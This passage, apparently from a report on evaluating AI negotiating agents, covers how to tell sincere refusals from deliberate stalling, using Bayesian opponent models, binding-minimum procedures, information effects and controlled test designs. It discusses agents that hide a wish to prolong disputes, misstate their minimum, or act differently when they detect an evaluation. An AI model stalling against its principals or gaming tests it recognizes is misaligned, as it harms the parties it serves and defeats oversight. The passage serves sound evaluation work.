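However, agents do not always act on the limits they are given. In one of the training runs, the trained seller obtained an average price slightly above the buyer's limit, even though the buyer, an untrained Qwen3-8B, had been told that it could buy the same goods elsewhere at that limit. An agent that overpays by mistake may also refuse good offers by mistake.

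The instructions may also contain more than a number. The rice buyer was told that it was on a budget but would pay a little extra for convenience, which could raise the price it accepts by an unknown amount. A supplier might tell its agent to settle above 60 but not to look weak. Instructions can also restrict what the agent is allowed to sign, which gives it a separate reason to refuse.

### Inferring a limit from earlier offers

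Designers of negotiating software have long tried to infer an opponent's limit from its behavior, as part of opponent modelling. *Learning about the opponent in automated bilateral negotiation* (Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues, 2015) surveys these methods. Designers usually assume that negotiators concede as a deadline approaches and stop near their limit.

The survey describes the approach of Zeng and Sycara (1998), in *Bayesian learning in negotiation*, as the oldest and most popular. It starts with a prior, which is a list of possible reservation values and the probability of each, based on earlier negotiations or other knowledge. It also needs a model of what an agent with each reservation value would probably ask for at each stage. After every offer, Bayes' rule combines the two:

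P(*r* | offer) ∝ P(offer | *r*) × P(*r*).

Here *r* is a possible reservation value, and ∝ means "is proportional to". A reservation value becomes more probable if it predicted the offer better than the alternatives did.

A common model of concession, written for a seller's price, is

demand at time *t* = *D* − (*D* − *r*)(*t*/*T*)^(1/*c*),

where *D* is the opening demand, *T* is the deadline and *c* sets the pace. With *c* = 1, the demand falls in a straight line from *D* to *r*. With a smaller *c*, the agent holds firm until near the end.

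Suppose the supplier's agent opens at 140, with ten weeks to negotiate, and the manufacturer thinks the agent's limit is equally likely to be 60 or 90. If the agent concedes in a straight line, it will come down by 8 a week if its limit is 60 and by 5 a week if its limit is 90. The manufacturer allows for normally distributed deviations from either path, with a standard deviation of 5. The agent asks for 126 in week 2 and 110 in week 4.

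| | If the limit is 60 | If the limit is 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before any concession | 50% | 50% |
| Expected demand in week 2 | 124 | 130 |
| Probability after a demand of 126 | 56% | 44% |
| Expected demand in week 4 | 108 | 120 |
| Probability after a demand of 110 | 90% | 10% |

The two limits average about 63 when weighted by the final probabilities. The manufacturer's view hardly changed after one concession but changed a lot after two.

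The result depends heavily on the assumed deadline. The manufacturer would be 90% sure of the wrong answer if the agent had a limit of 90 and planned to finish in six and a quarter weeks. That agent would also lower its demand by 8 a week, so its demands in weeks 2 and 4 would be the same as those of an agent with a limit of 60 and ten weeks to go.

Stalling causes a worse error. Suppose the agent wants to drag things out and comes down by only 1 a week, to 138 and then 136. Such small concessions are unlikely under either limit, but they are so much more likely under 90 than under 60 that the manufacturer would end up more than 99.99% sure the limit was 90. It would then excuse the agent for refusing an offer of 80 that the supplier should have taken. The method fails because it considers only agents that want to settle. A tester can instead include the possibility that the agent is stalling,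 and base the prior on facts the agent does not control, such as what similar claims have won in court.

In *Game-theoretic LLM*, Hua, Liu and colleagues (2024) built a method for inferring what an agent values from the offers it refuses. Two agents divide books, hats and balls without knowing how much the other values each item. After each refusal, an agent revises its beliefs about those values, assuming that the other side either preferred the opposite share or hoped for a better one. With two of the three models tested, the true values remained among the possibilities about 95% of the time, and with the third about 80%. But the method doesn't account for an opponent that refuses offers to prolong the talks. Hua and colleagues warn that irrational opponents can cause wrong updates and that deceptive ones could exploit the method.

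### Inference with language models

A tester usually has few offers to learn from. Hindriks and Tykhonov (2008), in *Opponent Modelling in Automated Multi-Issue Negotiation Using Bayesian Learning*, put the typical number of moves before agreement at 5 to 30 and note that a single bid gives little information. The language-model agents in Liang and Xu's experiments averaged only about three rounds.

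Those few offers may depend on more than the agent's limit. Miceli-Barone and colleagues drew sellers' limits from the same ranges in every version of their game. Sellers got between 28% and 42% of the available gains, depending on the model, when only they knew both limits, and between 62% and 68% when only the buyer did. The better-informed side conceded towards the other side's ambitious opening price, although bargaining theory predicts that it should do well. A tester who inferred limits from these sellers' concessions would have had to allow for what each seller knew.

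*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar et al., 2026) found a similar effect when agents negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery and warranty. The final agreements depended much more on the first price anyone proposed than on how much the agents valued each term. If the manufacturer makes the first offer, the supplier's later demands may therefore partly reflect that offer.

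Messages might supply some of the missing evidence. In *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation*, Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026) used a language model to turn remarks about what matters to a negotiator into evidence for a Bayesian update. In six-party negotiations over a sports facility, the average squared error in the estimated preferences was 159 with this method and 189 with offers alone. However, the method assumes that the remarks are broadly truthful, which is doubtful given the honesty scores above. They also leave estimating reservation values to future work.

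### Allowing for error

A tester who offers exactly the estimated reservation value will fall short about half the time if the errors are symmetrical. Suppose the estimate is 60 and its error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10. The probability that an offer *x* is below the true reservation value is

1 − Φ((*x* − 60)/10),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An offer of 75 is 1.5 standard deviations above the estimate and falls short 6.7% of the time. An offer of 85 falls short only about 0.6% of the time.

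The tester needs a larger margin when the estimate is less certain. To keep the risk at 1%, the tester must offer about 83 if the standard deviation is 10, but about 107 if it is 20. Learning more about the supplier's position could therefore save the manufacturer a good deal of money.

The calculation depends on the assumption about errors. In the example with two possible limits, the manufacturer ended up assigning a 90% probability to a limit of 60 and 10% to a limit of 90. An offer of 85 would therefore fall short 10% of the time, far more often than the normal distribution suggests. A mistaken deadline or an undetected bluff can also shift the whole estimate, and the standard deviation will not reflect that error.

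If the agent can keep bargaining, the offer also has to beat what the agent expects to gain by continuing, so the tester would also have to estimate what the agent expects from the manufacturer.

### Offers with several issues

Most settlements involve more than a sum of money. Suppose the supplier's agent last proposed a payment of 100 within 30 days, plus a new order for 500 units. The manufacturer would rather pay 120 after 90 days and order 300 units. The manufacturer can't tell which deal is better for the supplier without knowing how much the supplier cares about the amount, the payment date and the size of the order.

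Negotiating software can estimate an opponent's priorities. Baarslag and colleagues explain that many programs count how often the opponent changes each term, since it probably cares less about the terms it keeps changing. The agent in *ChargingBoul* (2025) uses a frequency-based method and updates its estimate after every bid. But such estimates add another source of error, and a tester can do without them.

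The simplest way is to match the agent's own last proposal on every issue and improve one of them. The manufacturer could offer 110 within 30 days and an order for 500 units. Many opponent models assume that an agent's total value for a deal is a weighted sum,

*u* = *w*₁*e*₁(*x*₁) + … + *w*ₙ*e*ₙ(*x*ₙ),

where *xᵢ* is the term agreed on issue *i*, *eᵢ* measures how good that term is for the agent, and *wᵢ* is the importance of the issue. If only the payment changes, every other part of the sum stays the same. The offer is then better for the agent as long as it gives the payment any positive weight, however small. In the language used earlier, this is a dominating offer relative to the agent's stated demand.

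The method assumes that the list of issues is complete, but the supplier might also want something unlisted, such as an admission of fault. The manufacturer might also add a term without thinking of it as an issue, such as a standard clause that gives up all future claims. The manufacturer can reduce this risk by sending back the agent's own draft with only the payment changed.

The agent must also prefer more of whatever the tester increases. Hindriks and Tykhonov allow for preferences that peak in the middle of a range, as they might for a quantity of goods. An order for 5,000 units could be worse for a supplier than one for 500 if its factory cannot make that many. Issues can also affect each other. A larger order might be welcome with 90 days to deliver but useless with 30. Money is usually the safest thing to increase, although people defending a sacred value may find even an offer of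 more money insulting.

A tester can also assume that the agent would have accepted its own proposal. Baarslag and colleagues describe several methods that rely on this assumption, but an agent may propose terms only because it expects the other side to refuse them. In that case, the test is useful because it exposes the proposal as insincere.

The supplier's limit may also have risen since its agent made the proposal, for instance because a court has since made a large award in a similar case. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) observes that methods for adapting to an opponent generally assume fixed reservation values, and that freight negotiators take a withdrawn offer as a sign of bad faith. A tester could wrongly suspect an agent of bad faith when it refuses its earlier terms because its limit has risen, so it is best to match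 a recent proposal.

### Asking for a binding minimum

A tester can also ask the agent for its minimum and make the answer binding. In some experiments with the ultimatum game, responders state the lowest offer they will accept before they see the actual offer. If the offer is at least that high, the deal goes through on the offered terms, and otherwise there is no deal. The tester can then locate the step in the agent's acceptance curve from one answer instead of a series of offers.

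If the manufacturer has already sealed its offer, the supplier's agent cannot raise the payment by exaggerating the minimum it would accept. It can only lose a deal it would have liked. But if the manufacturer can see the agent's answer before making its offer, the agent has a strong incentive to name a high figure.

The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure, proposed in 1964, replaces the sealed offer with a random price. Suppose the supplier's agent states a minimum price, and a computer then picks a price between 0 and 200, with every price equally likely. The manufacturer pays the computer's price if it is at least the stated minimum; otherwise, the case goes to court.

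A sincere agent with a reservation value of 60 does best by saying 60. If it says 80, it misses the deals between 60 and 80, all of which are better than going to court. If it says 40, it may have to accept a price between 40 and 60, which is worse than going to court. The agent gains nothing by exaggerating, because its answer affects whether there is a deal but never the price.

The supplier loses little by answering falsely, however. Saying 80 instead of 60 matters only if the price falls between them, which happens 10% of the time and then costs the supplier 10 on average. The expected loss is therefore 1, or $1,000. If the manufacturer might see the answer and use it in later talks, protecting the supplier's bargaining position could easily be worth more than that.

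Both procedures have a deeper problem when an agent values the conflict. They encourage the agent to report the point at which it prefers a deal, and that point reflects whatever it gains from the dispute. The spiteful agent that cared equally about the manufacturer's losses and the supplier's gains had a threshold of 95, so it would truthfully report 95. The tester might then conclude that the supplier needed that much, even though anything above 60 would have left the supplier better off than going to court.

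An agent can also hide a wish for delay. Suppose that without a deal, the claim stays open for the six months until trial, so the agent that gains from delay again has a price of 132. The manufacturer will not risk paying more than 130, so the random price now lies between 0 and 130. Any answer above 130, whether 131 or 1,000, avoids a deal, so the rules give the agent no reason to reveal its actual price.

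If the agent would rather look reasonable, it can say 100. It then has a 23% chance of having to settle, at an average loss of 17, so the expected cost of looking reasonable is about 4. That is roughly a third of the supplier's net gain from one month of delay.

Baarslag and colleagues note that systems that learn a user's preferences assume the user is willing to share them, or at least does not try to misrepresent them. A tester in a dispute can't assume this and should compare the agent's answer with an independent estimate. If the supplier can expect 60 from the court and its agent truthfully answers 132, the agent must be counting on something else worth 72.

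## How can an offer change what the agent will accept?

An agent can learn something from an offer about whoever made it. The **information effect** is the change in a negotiator's beliefs from receiving an offer, as distinct from the value of the offer's terms. It can lead an agent that sincerely asked for 100 to refuse 110.

### An offer can show that the other side has money

Suppose the supplier's agent thinks there is a 20% chance that the manufacturer can pay 200 and an 80% chance that it can pay at most 90. The agent could hold out for 160, which would cost 5. A rich manufacturer would give in 75% of the time, and a poor one never would. If holding out fails, the supplier goes to court and gets its 60.

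The overall chance of success is 0.2 × 0.75 = 15%, so holding out is worth

0.15 × 160 + 0.85 × 60 − 5 = 70.

The agent asks for 100 and means it, since 100 is a good deal more than 70. Then the manufacturer offers 110. A poor manufacturer could not have done that, so the agent now knows that it is dealing with a rich one, and holding out is worth

0.75 × 160 + 0.25 × 60 − 5 = 130.

The agent should refuse. Its only goal is still money for the supplier, but the offer has raised its continuation value by 60, so 110 is now 20 too low.

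Offering exactly 100 would not get around this, because a poor manufacturer couldn't pay 100 either. Signing a binding proposal that the agent itself had made at 100 might, because the dispute would end before the agent could use what it had just learned from the signature. With a new offer, the agent can use what it learns when deciding whether to accept.

If *q* is the agent's probability that the manufacturer is rich, holding out is worth 55 + 75*q*. Suppose that rich and poor manufacturers are equally likely to make any offer up to 90, so that such offers leave *q* at 20%. The agent then accepts offers from 70 to 90, refuses those between 90 and 130, and accepts those of 130 or more. A tester who saw it accept 85 in one trial and refuse 110 in the next might attribute the difference to random error, even though both decisions were correct.

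Real offers are rarely as conclusive as this one, since a poor manufacturer might borrow the money. If a rich manufacturer is ten times as likely as a poor one to offer 110, Bayes' rule raises *q* from 20% to 71%. Holding out is then worth about 109, slightly less than the offer, so the agent should accept. If a rich manufacturer is twenty times as likely to make the offer, *q* rises to 83% and holding out is worth about 118, so the agent should refuse. A tester would need to know the agent's beliefs quite precisely to predict whether it will accept.

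In this example, the manufacturer could settle the matter by going up to 135, because the agent has nothing more to learn about its means. Other agents might keep learning. Suppose an agent responds to every offer *x* by concluding that it has an 80% chance of getting a quarter more by waiting and a 20% chance of ending up in court. Refusing is then worth

0.8 × 1.25*x* + 0.2 × 60 − 5 = *x* + 7,

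which is always more than the offer. This agent cares only about money, yet it refuses everything, just like an agent that values the dispute above any sum. With a 75% chance instead of 80%, it would settle at 160. The more optimistic agent must be wrong eventually, since no manufacturer can keep adding a quarter, but a tester who stops at two or three offers won't see that.

A low offer can have the opposite effect. If the manufacturer offers 65 and opens its books to show that it can't pay more than 90, *q* falls to zero and holding out for 160 becomes pointless. The agent should now take the 65, which it would have refused before seeing the books, because it is 5 better than going to court.

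### An offer can show that the claim is worth more

The manufacturer may also know more about the claim than the supplier does. Perhaps it has internal emails that would persuade a court that it cancelled the order in bad faith. A sudden offer of 110 might then mean that the court would award far more than 60.

This inference raises the agent's outside option, while the earlier one raised only its hopes of a better settlement. The difference matters when the offer is final. An agent that has learned only that the manufacturer is rich should accept a final offer of 110, because it would get only 60 by refusing, but an agent with good reason to expect 150 from the court should refuse.

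In *Information-Signaling in Pre-Trial Bargaining*, Guerra, Lavie and Turrini (2025) work through a case of this kind. A buyer and a seller are in dispute over a defective phone. The seller knows whether the defect is worth 150 points or 50, while the buyer knows only that there is a two-thirds chance it is 150. The seller makes a single offer. If the buyer refuses, they go to trial, which costs each of them 30 points, and the seller has to pay the buyer the full value of the defect.

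The buyer therefore ends up with either 120 or 20 from a trial. A seller who owes 50 would lose 80 at trial, including costs, so has no reason to offer more. Any offer above 80 proves that the defect is worth 150, so the buyer should refuse it unless it is at least 120.

The buyer can't be sure which kind of seller made an offer *S* between 20 and 80. In equilibrium, the buyer accepts it with probability 60/(180 − *S*), which is just low enough that a seller who owes 150 gains nothing by pretending to owe 50.

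| Offer | How often a rational buyer accepts |
|---|---|
| Below 20 | never |
| 20 | 37.5% |
| 50 | 46% |
| 80 | 60% |
| Above 80 but below 120 | never |
| 120 or more | always |

Raising the offer from 80 to 100 takes the rate of acceptance from 60% to zero, although the buyer wants nothing but points.

The researchers also ran the game with 2,041 people in Britain, each paired with a computer that played the other role. The computer offered only 20 or 120, so the experiment doesn't show whether human buyers would refuse 100. But when human sellers owed 150, 16% of their offers were between 81 and 119, and the computer, following the theory, turned them all down. A tester could easily make the same mistake and choose an offer that is high enough to reveal a strong claim but too low to settle it.

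Human buyers accepted the offer of 120 in 92% of cases. In another version, sellers could back an offer by promising to pay a penalty if they lost at trial. The computer never attached this promise to its offer of 120, and acceptance fell to 86%. Guerra and colleagues suggest that buyers took the missing promise as a bad sign. Refusing could not have gained them anything, but it did them little harm, since a trial against a seller who owed 150 would also have brought them 120. An agent might similarly turn down 110 because the manufacturer could have put the money in escrow and chose not to.

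### The company acquisition problem

*The winner's curse in bilateral negotiations* (Samuelson and Bazerman, 1984) reports the classic experiments on this kind of inference. In the best-known problem, one company wants to buy another. The target's shares are worth between $0 and $100 each under its present management, with every value equally likely. Only the target knows the value. Whatever it is, the shares are worth 50% more to the buyer.

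The target accepts a bid of $60 only when its shares are worth $60 or less to it. The shares the buyer gets are therefore worth $30 on average to the target and $45 to the buyer, who loses $15 a share on average. A buyer who overlooks this might expect a profit, because the average over all possible values is $50 to the target and $75 to the buyer. Any successful bid of *B* buys shares worth 0.75*B* to the buyer on average, so the best bid is zero, even though a sale would always create value. This is **adverse selection**, in which the better-informed side accepts mainly when the deal is bad for the other.

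The supplier's agent would face the reverse of this problem if the manufacturer knew what the claim was worth. Suppose the buyer knows the value of the shares and the agent selling them does not. The agent's best guess is $50, and the buyer offers $60. The buyer profits at that price only if the shares are worth more than $40 to their present owner. If all such buyers are equally likely to offer $60, the average value to the owner is $70, so the agent should refuse. On the same assumption, an offer of *x* implies an average value of 50 + *x*/3, so the agent should accept nothing below $75. An agent that would have sold for $55 before the offer arrived would therefore be right to turn down $70 afterwards.

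Acceptance can carry the same information. *The Price of Anarchy in Markets for Lemons* (2026) points out that when a buyer knows something about an item's quality, the buyer's acceptance of a price should lead the seller to raise its estimate of that quality. A manufacturer that agrees to 100 without argument could therefore lead the supplier's agent to conclude that it asked for too little, and perhaps to try to withdraw if nobody has signed yet.

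Economists have extended the problem to repeated offers. *Bargaining With Common Values* (Vincent, 1989) models an uninformed buyer making offers to a seller who knows what the item is worth. Sellers with poor items are keener to settle, so a seller can show that its item is good by waiting. Vincent finds that long delays are often part of the equilibrium, and that the two sides may rationally break off talks even though both know that a deal would benefit them. *Bargaining with Interdependent Values* (Deneckere and Liang, 2006) finds that when the information problem is severe and offers come quickly, bursts in which agreement is likely are separated by long periods in which it hardly ever happens. Sincere bargainers can therefore produce a transcript with weeks of refusals and then a sudden settlement, which a reader might mistake for a staller finally getting what it wanted.

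### Do people and models draw these inferences?

Most people don't solve the acquisition problem. In *The Winner's Curse*, Thaler (1988) reports that more than 90% of participants made a positive bid, and most bid between $50 and $75, whether or not real money was involved. Practice hardly helped. In a follow-up study, 69 business students played 20 rounds and saw the company's true value and their own profit or loss after each one, but only five learned to bid a dollar or less.

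Samuelson and Bazerman suggest that this happens because negotiators act as if the other side knew only what they themselves know. An agent that made this mistake would judge the manufacturer's offer of 110 on its terms alone. The test would then be easier to interpret, because there would be no information effect.

Language models have made similar mistakes. In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had five models bid in auctions. In some auctions, the item was worth the same to every bidder, but each had only a rough estimate of its value. The bidder with the most optimistic estimate tends to win and overpay, which is called the winner's curse. In people, the curse is worse when winners pay their own bid than when they pay the second-highest bid, and all five models showed the same pattern. GPT-5-mini, one of the five, bid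 almost perfectly when it knew what the item was worth to it, so the hard part seems to be working out what winning implies about the other bidders' estimates.

Models can also infer something and fail to use it. The agents that Cosentino and colleagues tested in car sales inferred the other side's priorities early and accurately, but this did not reliably get them better terms. An agent might likewise remark that the manufacturer must have plenty of money and still accept the 110.

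None of this justifies assuming that a current model will fail to draw the inference, because the models in the auction study are well behind today's best and bargaining errors can fall steeply with capability. In Liang and Xu's supply-chain negotiations, the weakest tier of models accepted contracts that lost them money 19.2% of the time, compared with at most 0.6% for the stronger tiers. A tester could check the agent's model by giving it a version of the acquisition problem. The tester should change the story and the numbers, because the original is so well known that a model may have memorized the answer.

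### Discounting an offer because of who made it

The psychologists Lee Ross and Constance Stillinger proposed in 1988 that people value a concession less because an adversary has offered it, an effect they called **reactive devaluation**. *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution* (Ross, 1995) discusses it as a barrier to settling disputes. In an early experiment, Stillinger and her co-authors asked American pedestrians about a plan for deep cuts in both superpowers' nuclear weapons. When they attributed the plan to President Reagan, 90% of respondents said it was even-handed or favored the United States. The figure was 80% when they attributed the same plan to unnamed policy analysts, and 44% when they attributed it to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

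Some of that drop may be justified. Few pedestrians could work out how an arms treaty would affect each side, and a Soviet leader would be unlikely to propose one that he expected to weaken his own country. Using the proposer's identity as a clue is reasonable when the terms are hard to judge. It makes much less sense when the terms are as easy to judge as a $110,000 payment, which is worth the same to the supplier once it arrives, whoever sent it.

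Suppose the supplier's agent has a continuation value of 85 but discounts every offer from the manufacturer by a quarter. It values an offer of 110 at only 82.5 and refuses it. It would accept about 113, so a slightly better offer should overcome a bias of this size. The discount would probably be larger for vague terms, such as a promise of future cooperation, than for cash.

No published study seems to have tested reactive devaluation in AI negotiators. The nearest evidence is in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025). Four models (o3-mini, Deepseek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) wrote 4,800 short statements on subjects such as healthcare and international relations. Each model then rated how far it agreed with every statement under ten descriptions of who had written it, producing 192,000 ratings in total.

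Average agreement was above 90% when no author was given. It fell for all four models when the researchers said the author was "a person from China". The drop was largest for Deepseek Reasoner, a Chinese model, at about 6 points overall and 24 points on politics and international relations. Its agreement with one statement supporting Taiwan's independence was 85% when the author was described as "a person" and 0% when the author was described as Chinese. Its stated reason was that a Chinese person would be expected to support Beijing's position.

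The effect varied with the subject. Deepseek Reasoner agreed slightly more with statements about the war in Gaza when they were attributed to a Chinese author. More importantly, the models were assessing opinions rather than deciding whether to accept a deal, and they had no dispute with the supposed authors. A name can therefore change a model's assessment of identical text, which makes reactive devaluation plausible in AI agents, but the study gives little indication of how large it would be. A tester could adapt the design by presenting the same settlement as coming from the manufacturer, a mediator or the agent's own side.

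### Offers that look too good

A very generous offer can make people suspicious even if they have nothing against whoever made it. In three experiments in *Too good to be true* (Steinel, van Beest and van Dijk, 2014), participants responded to a proposed division of money when only the proposer knew the total. They rejected equal splits less often than offers that favored them, because they distrusted the generous offers.

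Vonasch, Mofradidoost and Gray (2024), in *People Reject Free Money and Cheap Deals Because They Infer Phantom Costs*, found similar behavior in ten studies with 4,205 people in the United States and Iran. In the first study, a man offered strangers a leftover cookie. 39.4% ate it when he offered only the cookie, but 20.5% did when he also offered them $2 to eat it. Participants in other studies suspected poison, scams and illegal work when they imagined being offered $100 to eat a free ice cream, or a construction job at up to $960 an hour where the normal wage was $15.

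The paper calls these imagined drawbacks phantom costs. People tend to infer them when they expect the other side to look after its own interests, when the offer goes against those interests, and when nothing else explains the generosity. An offer of 110 from a manufacturer that has resisted for weeks meets all three conditions. A stated reason reduces the suspicion, so the manufacturer might explain that it needs to close the case before a merger. But that explanation could bring back the other problem, since a company with a merger at stake may be willing to pay much more than 110.

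An agent can have good reason to refuse an offer it suspects won't be paid. Suppose that the supplier has to give up its claim before the money arrives and gets nothing if the manufacturer doesn't pay. An agent with a continuation value of 85 should refuse 110 if it thinks the chance of not being paid is above 1 − 85/110, or 23%. For an offer of 300, the threshold is 72%. A larger offer can therefore outweigh more suspicion, but it may also make the agent more suspicious. An agent that sees a 10% risk of not being paid at 110 and a 75% risk at 300 values the offers at 99 and 75, so it should accept the smaller offer and refuse the larger one.

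This weakens the evidence from very large offers, since an agent may refuse 300 simply because it doubts that the money exists.

Models may also see deception where there is none. In *Should I Trust You?*, Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked a language model to find lies in Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and often betray them. The model flagged many truthful messages as deceptive. The researchers built an alternative that extracts the moves a player proposes and uses a program trained on the game to estimate what each side would gain from them. The paper concludes that this method was usually right when it flagged a lie, but missed many lies. A negotiating agent as suspicious as the language model could mistake honest settlement offers for deception and turn them down.

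One way to check for this is to ask the agent. *Can LLMs be Scammed?*, a 2024 study, gave models suspicious proposals, such as a job that required a $3,000 entrance fee and promised $5,000 for every holiday package sold. The models had to answer yes or no and give a reason. A tester could ask a copy of the supplier's agent the same kind of question, although the reason it gives may not be what determined its answer.

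### Offers that look like a test

The agent may instead conclude that the offer is part of an evaluation and so nobody means to pay. Researchers found in 2025 and 2026 that leading models can often distinguish tests from ordinary use, and that some of them behave differently when they do. An offer of 300 from a manufacturer that could never pay more than 130 might reveal that the negotiation is a test.

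An agent that recognizes the test might accept the offer to appear cooperative, which would hide any wish to prolong the dispute. Or it might think the evaluators are checking whether it is gullible, and refuse an offer it would have taken in a real case. Neither response shows what the agent would do with the supplier's actual claim.

The tester therefore has to compromise on the size of the offer. Raising it removes some innocent reasons for refusing, such as the hope of a slightly better price, but also makes the offer look more like a fraud or a test. The most informative offer may be much smaller than the largest one the tester can make.

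### Which effects are mistakes?

Some of these effects make a sincere agent less likely to accept, and others make it more likely. Even a perfectly rational agent would show several of them.

| What the agent concludes | Effect on acceptance | Sound or mistaken? |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer can pay more | lowers it | Sound if a poorer manufacturer would be unlikely to make the offer |
| The claim is worth more | lowers it | Sound if the manufacturer knows more about the claim |
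| The manufacturer can't pay more | raises it | Sound if the evidence is hard to fake |
| The terms must be bad because an adversary offered them | lowers it | Mistaken if the terms are clear, but can be sound if the adversary understands them better |
| The money won't arrive | lowers it | Sound if payment is uncertain, mistaken if it is secure |
| The offer is a test | either | Often correct, but makes the result a poor guide to real disputes |
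| Nothing, because it looks only at the terms | raises it when the offer is a sign of wealth or a strong claim | Mistaken |

These effects can also cancel out. An agent that infers that the manufacturer is rich might still accept 110 because it thinks someone is testing it. The tester would record the same result for an agent that had made neither inference.

The sound inferences are the hardest to deal with, because a better agent will still make them. They add to the **false alarm rate**, the share of negotiators with no wish to prolong the conflict who refuse the test offer. If 40% of sincere agents refuse an offer of 110 because they conclude from it that they can expect 130 by waiting, the false alarm rate is at least 40% even if none of them makes a mistake. Using a stronger model could therefore raise the rate, since it is more likely to understand what the offer reveals.

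## How is the test built and run?

The supplier's agent might refuse 110 because it wants the dispute to continue, or because the offer made it think the manufacturer is rich. A tester can investigate this by copying the agent in the middle of the dispute and giving each copy a different offer, which is impossible with a human negotiator. This requires access to the agent. A supplier checking its own agent would have that access, but a manufacturer facing somebody else's agent would have less.

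### Fixing the benchmark and the terms

The tester chooses the benchmark and writes it down before making any offers. This makes it harder to decide, after a surprising refusal, that the agent must have needed more all along. The tester records the agent's latest proposal in full if the benchmark is the stated demand, or the estimate and its margin for error if the benchmark is the reservation value.

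The offer's terms have to be complete, or the agent may be objecting to a missing term. Thiessen and Holt (2017), in *Resolving Insurance Claims with Smartsettle ONE*, describe negotiating software made by their employer. The two sides first agree on the full text of a settlement with only the amount left blank. In their example, the insurer will pay between $0 and $100,000, and the claimant gives up all claims under the policy and promises confidentiality. A tester can likewise give every copy of the agent the same document, changing only the amount. An agent that objects to the confidentiality clause then has to say so before it sees the offer.

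The document should also specify the payment date, how long the offer stays open and what happens if payment is late. The agent needs authority to sign it, or it cannot accept the offer.

### Copying the negotiation

The state of a language-model agent is mostly text: its instructions, the transcript so far and any saved notes. A tester who stores all of this at the end of week six can start any number of copies from that point. Each copy receives one offer, in the same words and at the same moment, and has no information about the others.

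Models choose their words partly at random, so identical copies may respond differently to the same offer, and the tester has to sample each offer many times. If 12% of 25 copies refuse an offer of 110, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points. With 100 copies, it is about 6. The tester should leave the model's temperature, the setting that controls this randomness, where it would be in a real negotiation. Setting it to zero makes the responses more repeatable but hides how much they would normally vary.

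A hundred copies of one negotiation show only how the agent behaves at one moment in one dispute. If the agent happened to take a stubborn line in week three, every copy includes that history. Running the test on 20 separate negotiations, with six offers each and 25 copies per offer, would take 3,000 responses, which is practical with software.

### Choosing the offers

If the benchmark is 100, the tester might offer 50, 80, 95, 105, 110 and 140, then plot how often the agent accepts each offer to estimate its acceptance curve.

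The offers just below and just above the benchmark show whether the agent needs what it demands. An agent that needs 100 should accept 105 much more often than 95. If it accepts both, the demand was only a bargaining position, and its real threshold is lower. If it refuses both equally often, something other than the shortfall of 5 was preventing a settlement.

The offer of 50 tests the agent's competence, because the supplier would do better in court. An agent that accepts 50 may be accepting every offer, in which case its acceptance of 110 is poor evidence that it wants to settle. The offer of 140 shows whether a higher price changes the agent's response.

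### Control groups

Suppose 30% of the agent's copies refuse an offer of 110. To find out whether that is unusual, the tester needs a control group of agents with no reason to prolong the conflict. They should run on the same model and have the same instructions, except that their supplier gains nothing from keeping the claim open.

If the controls refuse 110 in 12% of copies, the difference is 18 points. With 100 copies in each group, that difference is 3.2 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. With 25 copies in each group, it is only 1.6 standard errors, and the tester should collect more data. The controls' refusal rate also estimates the false alarm rate.

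A second comparison group should have a strong reason to prolong the conflict, such as a payment to the supplier for every week of delay. Glozman and colleagues similarly created their false negotiators by changing the payoffs. If these agents accept 110 as readily as the controls do, either 110 is worth more to them than delaying or the model isn't responding to the incentive. The tester then has no reason to treat acceptance as a sign of sincerity.

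A fair control group is hard to build because sincere agents tend to settle. If the control negotiations start from week one, many will end before week six, and those still running will involve unusually stubborn or unlucky agents. The tester could instead give the controls the same six-week transcript as the agent under test and change only their instructions. This gives all the agents the same history, but the controls inherit refusals they might never have made and may continue that pattern. Both problems probably raise the controls' refusal rate, so if the agent under test still refuses much more often, that is stronger evidence of deliberate prolongation.

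### What counts as a settlement

An agent can agree to 110 and then keep the dispute alive by asking for a new clause, querying the bank details or saying that the supplier's board has to approve. The tester should therefore count a settlement only when the agent has executed it, by signing the document or issuing a binding command. Agreement in principle followed by stalling counts as a refusal. Setting a limit in advance, such as two further exchanges, helps by giving the agent time to ask a genuine question.

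According to the Canadian legal magazine Slaw (2021), mediators can guard against parties backing out by having them sign the settlement with the amount left blank. The mediator fills in the amount if the parties' final offers meet the agreed conditions. Because the parties have already signed, a party that wants to stall can't do so at a later stage.

The tester also needs to record responses accurately. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran 30 trials per condition with each of two models, comparing free conversation with structured messages for offers, acceptances and rejections. Some of the failures they first counted in free conversation were errors by the software that detected agreements. After correction, free conversation succeeded in about 97% of trials for one model and 93.3% for the other, while structured messages succeeded in 100% for both.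 A tester who made the same error would mistake acceptances for refusals, which is another reason to give the agent an explicit command for accepting. The tester should also count garbled responses separately from acceptances and refusals.

### A scripted counterpart

Something must also play the manufacturer. If a second language model plays it, the tester can't tell whether a difference between two runs comes from the agent or its opponent. In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) solved this problem for TERMS-Bench by making the opponent a program whose rules they know completely.

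The program has a hidden *type* with three parts: a reservation value, a degree of urgency between 0 and 1, and a stance, which is conciliatory, neutral or aggressive. The agent sees only prices and messages and has to infer the type from them. The program follows a fixed policy. It never accepts an offer worse than its reservation value. Otherwise it accepts with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*g*)), where

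*g* = *α*Δ + *βκ* − *γ*(1 − √(*k*/*K*)) + *h*.

Here Δ is how far the offer beats the reservation value, as a share of the price range, *κ* is urgency, *k* is the current round and *K* is the last one. The final term, *h*, depends on whether the agent has recently been conceding or holding firm. The program is therefore more likely to accept when the offer is good, its urgency is high and few rounds remain.

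If it doesn't accept, it usually makes a counter-offer, moving part of the way from its last price towards its reservation value, with some random noise. It may walk away, but only in the later rounds and only from an offer worse than its reservation value. A language model, GPT-5.2, puts these decisions into words but doesn't influence them.

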